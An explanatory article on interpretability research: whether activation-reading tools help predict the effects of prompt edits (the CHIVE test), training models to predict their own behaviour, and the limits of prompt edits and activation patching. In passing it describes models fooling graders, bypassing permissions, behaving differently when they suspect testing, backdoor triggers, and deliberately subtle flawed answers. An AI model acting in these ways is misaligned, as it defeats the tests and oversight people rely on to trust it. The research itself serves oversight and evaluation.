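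The score is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors.

| Evidence available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
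| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. With Opus, the researchers also varied the number of calls and the number of positions each call covered. The change from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 and was never clearly different from zero.

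The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, whether it answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first, and across all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings but found no gain. The team includes developers of activation oracles and NLAs, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

The test compares reading activations with reading the transcript as ways to predict an edit's effect without running it. Reading activations added no measurable benefit to reading the transcript. The edits supplied the right answers, so the test does not directly compare activation readers with edits.

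### Why the readings did not help

The predictors used information from the tools. For the randomNum error, an NLA description referred to a random integer between min and max, which helped the predictor identify the misleading names. But the tools also caused mistakes, which roughly cancelled out the gains.

In one case where the NLA helped, a user had asked for a small model to run a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that adding a requirement for natural-language replies would change the recommendation. With only the transcript, it gave the claim a probability of 0.50. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned that some models generate text and others don't, so the predictor concluded that the added requirement wouldn't help and lowered its estimate to 0.25. Adding the requirement did not change the recommendation.

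In another case, the NLA misled the predictor. A user asked about the goals of streamers without naming one, and Gemma looked up the streamer "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor attributed the lookup to Gemma picking a celebrity. Its estimate that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

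The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. For 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model check whether the descriptions explicitly stated the causal link. The judge found such a statement for only three claims (0.6%) when it read the descriptions of the tokens the predictor had chosen, and for 1.2% when it read those of every token in the transcript.

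Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one that supported the claim for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly duplicated information in the transcript.

Without a stated link, the predictor tended to answer that an edit would have no effect. The NLA therefore lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit did matter, and raised it from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't.

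The causal link may not be present in any one activation. An activation can represent both the parameter names and the expected range, but whether the names cause the error depends on what would happen with different names. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether researchers would need to examine the model's weights to find the link or could find it in the activations with better readers.

### Guessing the causes credited to NLAs

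Supporters of NLAs value them mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which this test doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues therefore asked whether a language model could suggest the same hypotheses without access to activations. They described four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of NLAs, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models finished training before that study came out.

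Three of the behaviours were the replies in Russian and other languages, the unreported conflict with a calculation tool, and the planned rhyme. In the fourth, a model had memorised a problem with a wrong label during training, so it kept giving a wrong answer although its reasoning had reached the right one. The table shows how many of the ten attempts included the cause the NLA was credited with finding.

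| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, top three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Not reporting the tool's result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Someone with only a description of the behaviour could therefore have come up with the NLA's hypotheses. This weakens one of the best arguments for the method, but four cases are a small sample. The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have emphasised details that pointed to those causes.

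Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, so they consider choosing between explanations more important than generating them. They think NLAs are more useful for scanning many transcripts for something unusual, when nobody has yet noticed a behaviour to explain.

### Training a model to predict the effects of edits

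The same experiments can train a model to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no to about 37,000 claims about edits, showing it its own transcript before each claim. They also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on claims from investigations it had run on itself.

Both models improved substantially on new investigations, coming within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without this training. They also improved on hint tests, which were not part of their training. In one test, the user gives an opinion about who is at fault in a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave this answer in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it hadn't. The larger model ranked the cases better after training but still gave this answer too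 rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

Success on hint tests alone can be misleading. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that helped another model predict their answers to altered questions. This training raised the paper's main score by 35 points with planted hints, but it raised prediction accuracy by 2 points when the questions were changed in more varied ways.

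Predicting the effect of a given edit is also of little direct use, because anyone who can suggest the edit can usually run it. A model that could name the cause itself would be more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models to write full explanations. On hint tests, the larger model's accuracy at deciding whether to blame the hint rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller one didn't improve. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

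The researchers also tested whether the trained models used privileged information about themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model the claims described. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result for sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated that of other models.

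This conflicts with work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who used the same two models and found that Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting what Qwen would answer without a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or may appear on varied tasks only with more training data.

The difference in the tasks could also explain it, because a copy of Qwen can work out a single-letter answer more easily than a whole response to an edited prompt. This would fit Binder and colleagues' finding that models fail to predict properties of their own longer outputs.

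### How much the test can show

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment it was supposed to predict, and one that could steer the model might come close to doing so. The restriction makes the comparison fair, but it means the result doesn't cover methods that change activations.

The selection of test cases is a more serious limitation. Every behaviour in the test occurred in at least 30% of responses to its prompt, and every true claim describes an edit that changes the behaviour. The test therefore contains the kind of case that prompt edits explain best. This doesn't by itself explain why the tools failed to help, because the baseline of 0.81 seems to leave room for improvement. Nobody knows how much, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

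The transcript is also misleading in some cases. When asked to choose two shows from a list, Qwen3-8B always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its written reasoning it cited the show's popularity. The show came first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool could have helped here by showing that the model was responding to the show's position. In a comment on the forum version of the study's announcement, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers said that such help had seemed plausible before the test, but that they now consider the tools less useful and reliable.

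Another objection is that nobody needs a tool to predict the result of an experiment they can run for a dollar or two. Karvonen and colleagues agree, and treat the test as a proxy for harder questions. Developers mostly use activation readers on questions with no known answer, so a test with known answers has to use different ones. Researchers have less reason to trust a tool on questions they can't check if it doesn't help on the test.

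Karvonen and colleagues explain in their announcement that the proxy is imperfect. Coding slips and odd choices in stories are simpler than the behaviours that concern Anthropic most, such as writing code to fool a grader, and a model may represent those behaviours more distinctly. Anthropic's system cards also tend to include claims about beliefs, such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". But such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed this as illegitimate, which is a prediction about a changed situation. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on readings as suggestive evidence, and reporting which evidence came from the tool and which was already visible in the transcript.

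### Where prompt edits fail

An edit can identify a cause only if it changes that cause and nothing else. About a tenth of the edits in the CHIVE test changed several things, accidentally or deliberately. The problem is worse when the suspected cause is present throughout the scenario. Suppose a model refrains from harming someone in a test, and researchers want to know whether it refrained only because it recognised the test. They would need a version that the model believes is real, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model has the opportunity to kill someone, as noted in the comment on the announcement.

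Editing a prompt to test a model's behaviour may itself reveal the test. If researchers add a line stating that nobody is monitoring the conversation, and the model then behaves well, the line may have made it suspicious, and its output may not show whether it did. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that linear probes could detect awareness of testing in every model they examined, with a best AUROC above 0.7. The models' written output only partly matched these internal signals, and the match varied greatly between models and layers. Reading activations could help researchers choose between edits by showing which ones raise the signs of suspicion, but the signal is too weak to establish what a model believes in a single case.

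Rare behaviour is difficult for a different reason. If a model misbehaves in 2% of its responses to a prompt, more than half of all 30-response samples will contain no example. If an edit reduced the rate to 0.5%, researchers would need roughly 850 responses to each version for a good chance of detecting the difference. More responses won't help if the behaviour depends on a phrase that nobody has tried, like the year 2024 in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. An activation reader may not help in that case either.

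A behavioural test also requires someone to recognise the behaviour. A model could deliberately give an answer with a flaw too subtle for its users to notice. If its activations represent the flaw, a method that reads activations might in principle detect it, but CHIVE couldn't, because neither the screening model nor the yes-or-no question would reveal it.

### Changing activations and measuring behaviour

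Researchers can also keep the prompt the same, change the activations, and measure how the output changes. They can do this by steering or by patching, which replaces activations from one run with the corresponding activations from another. Both methods use the model's internals to choose what to change and its behaviour to measure the effect. If steering a model away from suspicion makes it misbehave more often, that is evidence that suspicion was restraining it. Researchers can get this evidence without writing a perfectly realistic scenario.

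Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, combined patching with a prompt edit. They asked two models whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. Half the prompts included a remark that the user thought so. The remark lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a small Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek model. In a sample of 500 responses, Gemma explicitly mentioned the remark in only 4, and DeepSeek in 113.

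Responses vary from one run to the next, which makes their activations hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore ran the model over the same finished response twice, once with the remark in the prompt and once without it. At each position, they compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. This shows where the remark would have influenced the wording, even where the sampled text happened to be the same.

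They then trained a small network to change the activations at a middle layer so that the probabilities from one version of the prompt matched those from the other. The most important changes were at the tokens of the final question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response, not at the words that carried the reasoning. To check this in the unaltered model, the researchers patched those positions with activations from the other run and calculated:

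recovery = 1 − (difference in probabilities after patching) / (difference before)

Patching the chosen positions recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random positions recovered much less, so the chosen positions carry part of the remark's influence. But more than 80% of the difference remained in both models.

The prompt edit established that the remark affected the answers, and patching showed where some of its influence passed through the model. Neither method alone would have given both results. Im and colleagues present this as a response to the CHIVE finding, and it does show that activations can provide information that a transcript doesn't. But they knew the cause before they examined the activations, whereas the predictors in CHIVE had to judge whether a suspected cause was real.

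The experiment also supports the earlier doubts about reconstruction as a measure of success. When Im and colleagues trained their small network to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its output, it matched the activations better but the output worse. Recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4% for DeepSeek, and for Gemma the changes could leave the output further from the target than making no change.

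Changing activations by steering or patching may put the model in a state that no prompt could produce, a risk that editing the prompt avoids. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives artificial examples in which an unnatural activation switches on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The output still changes as predicted, so the experiment seems to confirm an explanation that is wrong for the unaltered network. The paper proposes training the intervention to keep activations closer to natural ones. Where a clean prompt edit is possible, researchers can also check whether it has the same effect.
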